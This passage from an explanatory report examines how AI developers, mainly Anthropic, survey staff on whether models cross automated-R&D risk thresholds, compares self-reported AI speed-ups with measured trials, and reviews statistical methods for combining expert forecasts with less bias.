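METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It had concerns about the answer options, and it doubted, based on its own earlier trials with software developers, that people could accurately judge AI's effects on their work. It considered the small sample, the framing and the follow-up minor issues.

METR also objected to what Anthropic inferred from the survey. A model that can't replace a researcher might still do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the direction. METR argued that this could greatly accelerate AI progress and so create the dangers that concerned Anthropic. The survey covered only AI research, but Anthropic's conclusion applied to R&D in every field. Anthropic treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic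 to argue for it explicitly.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the fact that months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model substantially automating any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report.

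Much of the evidence from public use did not exist when Anthropic made its decision in February. It supports the conclusion but doesn't make the original survey stronger. It is also more relevant to whether Opus 4.6 could automate a whole field than to whether it could replace one junior employee. The five people who first gave high answers may have been wrong about the junior employee, but METR's evidence doesn't directly show that.

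Anthropic controlled METR's access to private material and could veto publication of the review, so METR was not fully independent. METR published the review without redactions, and in it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the report, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. Even an unused veto could make a reviewer more cautious, but if METR did soften its review, its real criticisms were harsher than the published ones. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove sensitive information but not block a review.

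### Whether the design biased the result

Two of the survey's faults are certain, whatever the staff believed. The lowest option covered everything from 0 to 50 percent, and Anthropic counted a missing answer as a no. These faults make the published result less informative and slightly wrong, but they don't show that the staff underestimated the model.

The framing and the selective follow-up could have caused such an underestimate, but nobody has measured whether they did. Measuring it would require a comparison, such as giving a neutral questionnaire to a random half of the staff. Telling people the survey's purpose could also have led an employee who wanted stricter safeguards to give a higher answer in order to bring them about. Five of the sixteen gave high answers despite the table heading, so it did not stop them from disagreeing with management, though a neutral heading might or might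 not have produced a sixth.

Fear of giving an unwelcome answer is equally hard to assess. Anthropic contacted the five people directly, so whoever ran the survey could evidently link answers to names. An employee might have minded this, or might have expected colleagues to welcome a warning. Anthropic employs people to find faults in its safety case. One such group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, reviewed the evidence before the decision was made by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy.

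The outcome alone is weak evidence about bias. Suppose it became clear that no modest improvement could have turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher within three months. This result would be 98 percent likely if the true chance of such an improvement had been 2 percent, and 55 percent likely if it had been 45 percent, so it would favour the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1. Anthropic would need a series of such forecasts, recorded as exact probabilities, to learn whether its staff's estimates tend to be too low.

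### Later models and other developers

Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's most capable so far, with a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. A passage reproduced in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card* reports a survey of eighteen people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall with clarification.

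The apparent rise in support in the published totals, from none of sixteen for Opus 4.6 to five of eighteen for Mythos Preview, may come entirely from treating the two sets of answers differently. The Opus 4.6 total came after a follow-up, but Anthropic's remark suggests that the Mythos Preview total did not. Before any follow-up, support was five of sixteen (31 percent) for Opus 4.6 and five of eighteen (28 percent) for Mythos Preview.

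Surprisingly, the share of high answers didn't rise for a much stronger model. Chance could explain this, since the samples are small and Anthropic may have asked different people. Employees may also raise their standard for a replacement as they get used to better models. Or the improvements that raised benchmark scores may have done little to fix the problems staff had described with Opus 4.6, such as losing track of large codebases and struggling to revise plans. The totals aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

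If the four who gave a 50 percent chance count as high answers, the average probability for Mythos Preview could be anywhere from 14 to 64 percent. In *claude mythos the system card*, the blogger Zvi accepted that Anthropic's results were consistent with the model not being a replacement researcher, but complained that this was the wrong question. To rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer needs results that would be unlikely if it had, and five high answers out of eighteen don't meet that standard.

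In May, Anthropic concluded that another model, Opus 4.8, did not advance the frontier of capabilities beyond Mythos Preview. Such a comparison avoids judging each model from scratch, but it relies more on the earlier model's assessment, which here included a staff survey with a quarter of the answers on the high side.

Anthropic published another risk report in August. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, could have asked for an external review but had not. An external review had revealed the wording of the Opus 4.6 questionnaire and the missing answer.

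OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have published a comparable poll of their staff on whether a model had crossed a safety threshold. Anthropic's surveys have therefore attracted criticism that other developers have avoided, possibly because those developers don't pool staff judgements this way or do so without publishing the results.

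## Staff estimates of AI speed-up compared with measurements

METR objected to Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 partly because a model that can't replace a researcher might still greatly accelerate AI research. The version of Anthropic's policy that applied to its next major model, Mythos Preview, covers that possibility. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated R&D if it could take over the work of all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wants the threshold to trigger early in a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

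Speed-up is one of the few questions related to AI risk on which people's estimates can be compared with an outcome. Unlike the chance of a catastrophe, it can be measured within months. Researchers have people do some tasks with AI and others without it, and compare the times.

### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial of sixteen developers. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in a large software project she already contributed to. She forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided, for each task, whether she could use it. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR paid them $150 an hour. When they used AI, it was mostly Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code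 editor Cursor.

| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The confidence interval for the measured change in task time was +2 to +39 percent. Tasks with AI took about 1.5 times as long as the developers' later estimate implied, and about 1.9 times as long as the outside experts had predicted. The experts made this error even though METR had offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

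The developers were reasonably good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged only the effect of AI, perhaps because nobody does the same task with and without it, so ordinary work gives little feedback on the difference. In the screen recordings, developers who could use AI spent less of their time writing code and more writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. Some found this less effortful, which may have led them to think they were working faster.

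METR's trial is now a poor measure of AI's usefulness, because the models are long out of date and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to offer them. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) had found that AI saved 96 Google engineers about 21 percent of their time on a complex task, with a wide confidence interval. The more lasting finding from METR's trial is that the average of sixteen experienced developers' impressions of their own work could be wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

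### Whether the gap persists

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The estimated change in task time with AI was −18 percent for the returning developers (confidence interval −38 to +9 percent) and −4 percent for the new ones (−15 to +9 percent).

Selection bias probably made these figures too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30 and 50 percent of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty without it.

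Suppose AI reduces the time a developer spends on a fifth of her work by 90 percent, and the time she spends on the rest by 4 percent. Her total time then falls by 21 percent. If she keeps the first group of tasks out of METR's trial, METR will measure a saving of only 4 percent.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers therefore seem to have partly predicted where AI would help.

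METR knows of only one study that has compared estimated and measured AI speed-up for the same people, its own from 2025. It has not been able to repeat the comparison reliably with 2026 models, so nobody knows how large the gap between estimates and measurements is now. The later evidence consists mostly of self-reports. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI had increased their speed and, separately, the value of their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and, depending on the wording, between 1.4x and 2x for value.

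Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those with unusual views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR examined seven respondents who had each given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could inspect the public work of only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's employees reported the smallest increases in value of any group. They had read about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected a bias that other respondents still had, or they may have overcorrected. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. In either case, the staff knew about the same trial result, so their agreement does not independently confirm that the gains are small.

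### Two surveys at Anthropic

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers. Anthropic recruited 68 of them through posts on internal Slack channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people in twenty teams, a response rate of 31 percent. On average, respondents reported that Claude made them 50 percent more productive, compared with 20 percent a year earlier.

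If the people who replied to the direct messages reported a 50 percent gain and those who ignored them would have reported 30 percent, the average for everyone messaged would be 36 percent. The same calculation can't be done for the Slack posts, because Anthropic doesn't say how many people saw them. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

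Anthropic noted that the average estimate roughly matched a 67 percent rise in the number of code changes merged per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. But engineers can split the same work into more changes, or make changes that matter less. Respondents estimated that 27 percent of their work with Claude was tasks they would not otherwise have done, such as building nice-to-have dashboards.

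The much larger 4x figure appeared in the April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, explains that it came from a March poll of 130 employees on research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic finds a large gain plausible but expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, citing METR's research and the possibility that many respondents did not think carefully about the question.

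### How one improvement can be both 5x and 1.4x

METR (2026) distinguishes how much AI speeds up the tasks people used to do, how much it speeds up the tasks they do now, and how much it raises the value of their work. The gain in value should lie between the two speed-ups if people judge AI's effects correctly and choose their tasks sensibly. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics.

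A hypothetical researcher spends four hours a day planning experiments and four hours programming them. A plan takes an hour and a program takes five, so she averages 4 plans and 0.8 programs a day. AI then cuts the time for a program to one hour but doesn't speed up planning. On the same schedule, she now produces 4 plans and 4 programs a day.

In METR's example, a worker's old workload would take 4.8 hours with AI instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.67x. Her new workload would take 24 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3x. The example measures the value of her work as the square root of the number of plans times the number of programs. Value rises from 1.79 to 4, or 2.24x, which is less than the increase in programs because extra programs are worth less without extra plans.

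Faster researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a rough formula for the rate of progress in AI R&D:

(speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If every researcher gained as much as the one in the example and computing power stayed the same, R&D would be 1.56 times as fast (2.24^0.55). Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this R&D and one-third to larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress would therefore be 1.37 times as fast (2/3 × 1.56 + 1/3).

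| What someone might report | Size of the gain |
|---|---|
| Programs written | 5x |
| Speed on her current tasks | 3x |
| Value of her work | 2.24x |
| Speed on her former tasks | 1.67x |
| Progress in AI R&D | 1.56x |
| Overall AI progress | 1.37x |

An employee who answers "5x" and a company that reports much less than a doubling of progress could both be right.

### What a fourfold gain would mean

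Redwood Research lists four possible meanings of Anthropic's figure. Staff might be as productive as if they all worked four times as fast without AI. The company might be as productive as if it had four times as many staff without AI. Last week's work might have taken four times as long without AI. Or the figure might reflect the share of the work that AI does. Quadrupling the number of staff helps much less than quadrupling their speed, because colleagues who work in parallel have to coordinate and wait for one another.

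On the first meaning, Redwood Research considered 4x very unlikely and guessed 1.55x, with low confidence. By its formula, a true 4x would make overall AI progress 1.75 times as fast, while 1.55x would make it 1.18 times as fast. Redwood also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the poll. Anthropic later referred readers to the Opus 4.7 system card for more on the method.

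Doubling the rate of progress would take a speed-up of about 5.3x by this formula. Anthropic estimated in the system card that doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40x. Redwood Research thought that a 40x speed-up, taken at face value, would much more than double progress. The formula is also uncertain. Redwood Research considers exponents on staff speed from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold speed-up makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Whether a fourfold speed-up is enough to double progress therefore depends on the exponent, which staff surveys cannot test.

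### Counting code and rating research

Speed-up can also be estimated from the amount of code merged. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day as before they had coding agents. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, tried to work out what the eightfold increase implies for researchers' total output. In his simplest model, if researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helped only with code, their output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

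Kwa shows that the estimated overall speed-up hardly depends on whether extra code can substitute for other work. If code were a poor substitute, researchers would spend less time coding once AI made it quick, and AI would have had to speed up coding even more for them to produce eight times as much code. These two effects nearly cancel at this level of output. The estimate is far more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding, since a quarter would give 1.7x and three-quarters would give 4.8x.

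Kwa settled on a speed-up of about 2.5x, and warned that others at METR disagree. This could be too high if AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or if staff write code of little use because it is easy or fun. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Adjusting for the middle of that range brings Kwa's more cautious model down to about 2x. But his models leave out any help with work other than coding.

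In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of research automation. It reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. The index measures the share of work Claude led, not how much faster the work went. If Claude took over 26 percent of a fixed workload and the staff lost no time supervising it, they could finish the rest in 74 percent of the original time, a speed-up of only 1.35x. If Claude led projects that nobody would otherwise have started, the staff's existing work might not go any faster.

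Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. This avoids asking employees to imagine working without AI, but a model that consistently misclassifies assistance as leadership would repeat the error across thousands of ratings. The rise since February is more informative than the level if the raters and their standards stayed the same.

Anthropic also checked directly for faster progress, using an index of its models' benchmark scores. With Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison began. Yet Anthropic concluded that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, and credited the gains to human research. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card, one of Anthropic's reasons was that early claims of large gains from AI had not held up when investigated.

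Another reason was that any acceleration until then would have come from earlier models, not from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research considered this backward, because if weaker models had already sped up progress, a stronger one should do so even more. Later evidence somewhat supports Anthropic's conclusion. In June, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, had automated R&D abilities in line with the expected trend, and that METR's tests were consistent with Anthropic's assessment. In September, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated R&D as low.

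### Which figures are comparable

| Figure | What it measures | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Speed on tasks listed in advance | Recorded times | 0.84x |
| METR's second trial | Speed on tasks listed in advance | Recorded times | 1.22x for returning developers, 1.04x for new ones |
| METR's 2026 survey | Speed | Self-report | 3x |
| METR's 2026 survey | Value of work | Self-report | 1.4x to 2x |
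| Anthropic's 2025 survey | Productivity | Self-report | 1.5x |
| Anthropic's 2026 poll | Output on projects staff would have done anyway | Self-report | 4x |
| Redwood Research | Equivalent speed of all staff | Informed guess | 1.55x |
| Kwa | Equivalent speed of researchers | Model using code counts | About 2.5x |
| Anthropic's system card | AI's effect on overall progress | Company's judgement | Well short of 2x |
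| Anthropic's automation index | Share of R&D that Claude leads | Ratings by its own models | 26% |

METR's two trials measured the same thing, although the people, tools and tasks changed. Redwood Research and Kwa were estimating nearly the same quantity, so the difference between 1.55x and 2.5x is a real disagreement. METR's questions about value measure something close to that quantity for individual workers.

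The 4x poll is harder to interpret. Its wording refers to work that staff would have done without AI, so the answer should be a cautious estimate of the gain in value. But METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think instead about the tasks they now do with AI, which would make the answer too high. The poll is consistent with Anthropic's judgement about overall progress but can't confirm the 26 percent figure.

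### Which way the error runs

If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI speeds them up, the company's models will look closer to the threshold, and so more dangerous, than they are. The developers in METR's trial overestimated their speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their true speed-up would be 2.7x instead of 4x, and by Redwood Research's formula overall progress would be 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.75. But Anthropic's staff are a different workforce with much better tools, so there is no particular reason to expect the same factor, and nobody has published a trial at Anthropic that would measure theirs.

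The questionnaire on Opus 4.6 could have biased answers in the opposite direction, since it told sixteen employees that management did not expect to see the abilities in question. The same employee could therefore overstate how much a model helps her and understate its ability to replace her. Anthropic has reasons to welcome both errors, because it sells Claude as a tool that makes programmers more productive and faces extra safety requirements if Claude becomes too capable.

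Anthropic also adjusts its staff's answers before relying on them. It discounted the high answers in its surveys on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and treated a 4x speed-up as an overestimate. All three adjustments made the models look less dangerous. The last is well supported, since METR had measured that kind of error and Redwood Research's guess was lower still. But such one-sided checks can leave the estimate of risk too low even when the staff's answers were too high.

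In the 2025 trial, the economists and machine-learning experts were further off than the developers, in the same direction, so replacing the insiders with outsiders would not have helped. The rule that insiders understate risk is therefore too simple for correcting staff estimates. Raising every estimate from Anthropic's staff would probably make the 4x figure less accurate, while lowering every one could hide a real warning in the answers about replacing researchers.

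## Ways to collect and combine insider estimates with less bias

Raising or lowering every staff estimate would correct some and distort others, so it is better to keep bias out of the estimates from the start. Suppose an AI developer with 400 technical employees wants to know how likely its new model is to cross a capability threshold within three months.

### Choosing whom to ask

The developer should start with a written list of everyone eligible, such as all technical staff employed on a certain date, because nobody can calculate a response rate without one. It should then draw names at random and publish how many people it invited and how many answered. If it invites 80 people and 72 answer, non-response can bias the average only slightly.

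After reviewing Anthropic's survey of sixteen employees, METR recommended a larger sample. If none of 72 randomly chosen respondents said yes, we could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 4 percent of the staff would. But the larger sample would not reduce guidance bias.

A random draw will also pick people who have hardly used the model. METR was especially sceptical that such people could judge how much the model would improve with better tools, and it wanted Anthropic to describe what access respondents had and for how long. Excluding light users would bring back selection bias. Instead, the developer could give everyone it selects a few paid days to use the model before they answer.

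Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, advise against measuring uncertainty by mailing a questionnaire to many experts. They recommend interviewing experts one at a time, or having a panel meet, discuss the questions and then answer individually. This doesn't really conflict with METR's advice, and the developer could follow both. A large random sample shows how common an opinion is among the staff, while a small panel that has studied the evidence for days may produce a better probability.

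The survey should also include independent experts and show them the same evidence as the staff. Otherwise, the two groups may disagree only because one knows more. The outsiders could give estimates before and after reading the developer's file. If the staff's average estimate is 5 percent and the outsiders' average falls from 20 to 8 percent, reading the file has closed 12 points of the 15-point gap. The outsiders may have moved because they learned something or because the developer presented its evidence persuasively. Giving a random half of them a second file, prepared by someone arguing that the model is dangerous, would show how much the presentation matters.

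### Asking the questions

METR recommended more neutral wording than Anthropic had used, and either an answer option close to zero, such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or a question that accepts any percentage. If sixteen people all chose Anthropic's lowest option, their average estimate could still be almost 50 percent, whereas METR's suggested option would keep it below 1 percent.

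Accepting any percentage makes averaging easier, but people find very small percentages hard to estimate. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn that experts may give 0 percent as the low end of their range even when they know zero is impossible. They suggest that thinking in frequencies, such as cases out of a thousand, sometimes helps. Since the form of the answer can change the result greatly, the developer could ask a random half of respondents for a percentage and the other half for "1 in X". If the halves disagree widely, it should publish both results and treat neither as precise.

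Respondents should answer privately before seeing anyone else's estimate, because Da and Huang found that hiding the consensus made the crowd's average more accurate. They can then discuss the question and answer again, and the developer can publish the average from each round.

Some respondents will misread the threshold however carefully the developer defines it. A short comprehension question would catch many of these mistakes before anyone gives a probability. If the developer also wants to interview respondents afterwards, it should interview all of them or a random sample, so that it checks low answers as often as high ones. The interviewer should not know the respondent's original answer.

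An outside organisation could collect the answers and keep the names from the employer. Employees who are afraid to speak may not trust an anonymous form that their employer runs. OpenAI fired three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

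Before sending the survey, the developer should publish how it will combine the answers and what result would lead to stronger safeguards. METR also suggested tracking measures that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model, such as improvements in algorithmic efficiency and spending on AI research.

### Weighting people by their answers to test questions

An organiser can identify the better forecasters by asking test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon know. Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which uses such questions, in the 1980s. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that she thinks the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. If she judges her own uncertainty well, about nine in ten true values will fall between her lowest and highest values.

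Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain how the test results become weights:

weight = C × I if C is at least α, and 0 otherwise

C is the expert's statistical accuracy, the p-value from a test of whether the true values fall into her ranges as often as they should. I is her informativeness, which is higher when her ranges are narrower. The analyst chooses the cut-off α that makes the combined forecast score best on the test questions. She scales the weights to add up to one and uses them to average the experts' probability distributions.

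Suppose two experts answer ten test questions. For the first, one true value falls below her range, one falls above it and four fall in each half, so her C is 0.83. For the second, two fall below his range, two fall above it and three fall in each half, so his C is 0.10. If his narrower ranges make his I twice as high as hers, their weights are in the ratio 0.83 to 0.20, which gives her about 80 percent of the weight and him about 20 percent. With a cut-off of 0.15 for C, he would get no weight.

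Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. They calculated weights from about 80 percent of each study's questions and tested them on the rest. The weighted combination had a better overall score than an equally weighted one in 42 of the studies. About three-quarters of the experts judged their own uncertainty badly enough to fail the accuracy test at the 5 percent level.

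The method also improved single-number forecasts. Cooke and colleagues report a 65 percent improvement over averaging the experts' middle values, meaning that the simple average's error was typically 1.65 times as large. The weighted method therefore reduced the error by 39 percent, not 65. Most of that reduction came from asking for ranges and combining full distributions, which reduced the error by 32 percent even with equal weights. Weighting by performance then removed about 12 percent of the remaining error.

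In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. Their middle values averaged 533, but the true number was 200. The median of the combined distribution was close to 200 with either kind of weight.

Cooke invented the method, and earlier tests by others gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen found performance weighting did better in only nine of fourteen studies, which could be chance. The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, leaving out three of the sixteen test questions could move seven of the twenty experts from no weight to all of it. In the 49 studies, the weighted combinations scored slightly lower on statistical accuracy than the equally weighted ones, but they scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower.

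A developer could ask its staff to predict the model's score on next month's tests, or how many of fifty research tasks it will finish unaided. Hanea and Nane recommend asking test questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. Someone who predicts a model's test scores well may still be poor at judging the risk of catastrophe.

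Rare events are poor questions for testing forecasters, because even a long period without one is weak evidence of whose estimate was right. If everyone on the staff underestimates the risk, no weighting of their estimates can fully correct the bias, because a weighted average can't be higher than the highest estimate.

### Correcting for shared information

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each respondent for her own estimate and her prediction of the others' average estimate. Private evidence affects her estimate more than her prediction, because she knows that her colleagues haven't seen it. The difference between the two therefore shows whether the private evidence raised or lowered her estimate.

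Let f be the average of people's own estimates and g the average of their predictions about the others. Palley and Soll's cautious correction, the minimal pivot, is

f + (f − g)

Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, proposes doubling the correction:

f + 2(f − g)

For example, the sixteen engineers had all read a 40-week project plan, and their private estimates averaged 52 weeks. Each gave the two equal weight, so their average forecast, f, is 46 weeks. An engineer predicting her colleagues' average forecast knows that they have read the plan too, and her best guess of their private estimates is her own forecast. She therefore predicts an average halfway between 40 and her own forecast, so the average prediction, g, is 43 weeks.

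| Method | Estimate, weeks | Weight on the plan | Bias if the plan is ten weeks too short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 46 | 50% | 5 weeks |
| Minimal pivot | 49 | 25% | 2.5 weeks |
| Neutral pivot | 52 | 0% | None |
| Best combination of all the evidence | 51.3 | 5.9% | 0.6 weeks |

Both pivots use only the engineers' reports, so the organiser doesn't need to know the plan's contents or reliability. The neutral pivot works so well here partly because the engineers happened to give their private estimates a weight of one half.

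Rilling tested the pivots on twelve datasets, on topics such as grocery prices, biased coins and basketball games. The neutral pivot had a smaller error than the simple average in all twelve, though two of the differences were not significant even at the 10 percent level. It reduced the error by 27 percent in one coin experiment and 12 percent for grocery prices, but by less than 1 percent in an early round of a basketball tournament. The advantage was also less certain in a coin experiment where the better-informed people had all seen the same extra coin flips. Employees who have all read the same confidential test report share their extra information in a similar way.

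Rilling proved that the neutral pivot beats the simple average for large crowds, and the crowds in his data had at least 46 people. In a panel of sixteen, random errors could outweigh the correction, because the neutral pivot triples the errors in people's own estimates.

The pivots can also fail badly on small probabilities. Suppose employees give an estimate of 5 percent and expect their colleagues to average 8 percent. The minimal pivot gives 2 percent and the neutral pivot gives −1 percent, which Rilling's procedure would replace with zero. If the employees believed 8 percent but lowered their own answers to please management, either correction would move the result further from what they believed.

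### Allowing for an error common to a group

Pivoting also can't help when everyone's private evidence is wrong in the same direction. *When everyone misses on the same side* (Chiang, Dai and colleagues, 2015) models this situation for earnings forecasts. Some analysts share a bias that varies by company, and neither adding analysts nor using the median removes it.

Chiang and colleagues counted how many analysts' forecasts fell on each side of actual earnings, ignoring the size of the errors. This measure explained 4.1 percent of the variation in share-price reactions, compared with 2.8 percent for a ranking based on the consensus error, which is indirect evidence that biased forecasts distort the consensus. *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026) offers more direct evidence from an experiment in which people repeatedly revised their estimates after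 seeing those of others. People made larger errors when their group had started with a larger shared bias, even after the analysis allowed for each person's own starting bias.

One remedy is to include the shared error when deciding how much weight a group deserves. If individual estimates have a standard deviation of s around the group's mean and the group's shared error has a standard deviation of c, the average of n people has an error variance of

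c² + s²/n

and the group's weight is one divided by this variance. For probabilities, it is convenient to work in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which treats a move from 0.1 to 1 percent as about as large as one from 1 to 9 percent. Nobody can answer exactly zero, though, because its log odds are infinitely negative.

In an invented example, the estimates of sixteen employees average 5 percent and those of ten outsiders average 15 percent, with both averages taken in log odds. The employees' estimates have a spread of 1 and a shared error of 0.8, and the outsiders' estimates have a spread of 1.2 and a shared error of 0.5.

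| | Staff | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Average in log odds | −2.94 | −1.73 |
| Variance | 0.64 + 1/16 = 0.70 | 0.25 + 1.44/10 = 0.39 |
| One divided by the variance | 1.42 | 2.54 |
| Share of the weight | 36% | 64% |

The weighted average is −2.17, or about 10 percent. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 23 percent. Other assumptions give different results:

| Assumptions | Weight on staff | Combined estimate |
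|---|---|---|
| As above | 36% | 10.3% |
| 64 staff instead of 16 | 38% | 10.1% |
| 40 outsiders instead of 10 | 29% | 11.1% |
| Staff's shared error is 0.5 and outsiders' is 0.8 | 72% | 6.9% |
| No shared error | 70% | 7.1% |
| No shared error, 64 staff | 90% | 5.6% |

Quadrupling the staff sample hardly changes the combined estimate, because nearly all the variance in the staff average comes from shared error. If an analyst ignored shared error, the larger staff sample would pull the combined estimate down nearly to the staff average.

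The shared errors are hard to estimate. A developer could base the values on how far each group's average missed on past questions, but there are no such questions for catastrophes, so the values are guesses. The developer should therefore publish the result for a range of values. If it had promised stronger safeguards at 5 percent, every row of the table would lead to the same decision, but at 8 percent the decision would depend on the shared error it assumed.

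The formula also assumes that a group's shared error is as likely to raise its estimates as to lower them. If past forecasts showed that staff estimates were usually too low by 0.5 in log odds, the developer should first add 0.5 to the staff average, which would raise the combined estimate to about 12 percent.

### Taking the forecast away from the organisation

Chile's budget rule limits government spending based on what revenue would be if the economy were at its long-run trend and copper sold at its long-run price. Two panels of independent experts supply the estimates used to calculate this revenue. Each member submits numbers individually, and the finance ministry drops the highest and lowest before averaging the rest. Using the panels prevents a minister from choosing a convenient copper price, and may help explain why Chile avoided the optimism of other official budget forecasts. Dropping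 the extremes limits any one member's influence, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel makes, such as expecting a copper boom to last.

In the 1980s, two large studies of earthquake risk at nuclear plants in the eastern United States reached very different average results, and in one of them a single expert's model accounted for much of the average. In 1997, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) published a procedure for handling such disagreements. Under this procedure, some experts argue for particular models, while others must evaluate all the models, including those they dislike. The evaluators then produce a probability distribution that should reflect the full range of views that well-informed specialists could defend. In the more thorough versions, a separate panel reviews the work from the beginning.

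If the SSHAC procedure were applied to a capability threshold, the engineers who trained the model would present their evidence and answer questions, but other people would set the probability. The most thorough SSHAC studies of earthquake hazards take years, whereas Anthropic released the system card for Mythos Preview only two months after the one for Opus 4.6. Large earthquakes are also too rare to show whether the procedure produces accurate probabilities.

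*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) reports that Google DeepMind commissioned outside professional forecasters through the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, to predict when AI models would reach certain scores on its tests of dangerous abilities. Such questions eventually have answers, so they can build up the track record that Cooke's weights require. But the company still chose the questions, and a model could score highly on the tests without causing a catastrophe.

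Developers can also forecast together. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on combined forecasts and surveys produced with other developers.

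Sharing forecasts would reduce errors peculiar to one company, such as those from a slanted questionnaire, but not errors common to the industry. Suppose the staff's shared error of 0.8 combines an industry-wide part of 0.6 and a company part of about 0.53, with the squares of the parts adding up to the square of the total. Pooling five companies would reduce the shared error only to about 0.65. The industry-wide part would remain because staff at all five chose to work in AI and their employers all benefit from a reassuring answer. The code permits shared forecasts without prescribing how to make them, so companies could use anything from a blind survey with random invitations to a conversation between executives.

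### Outsiders who work inside the company

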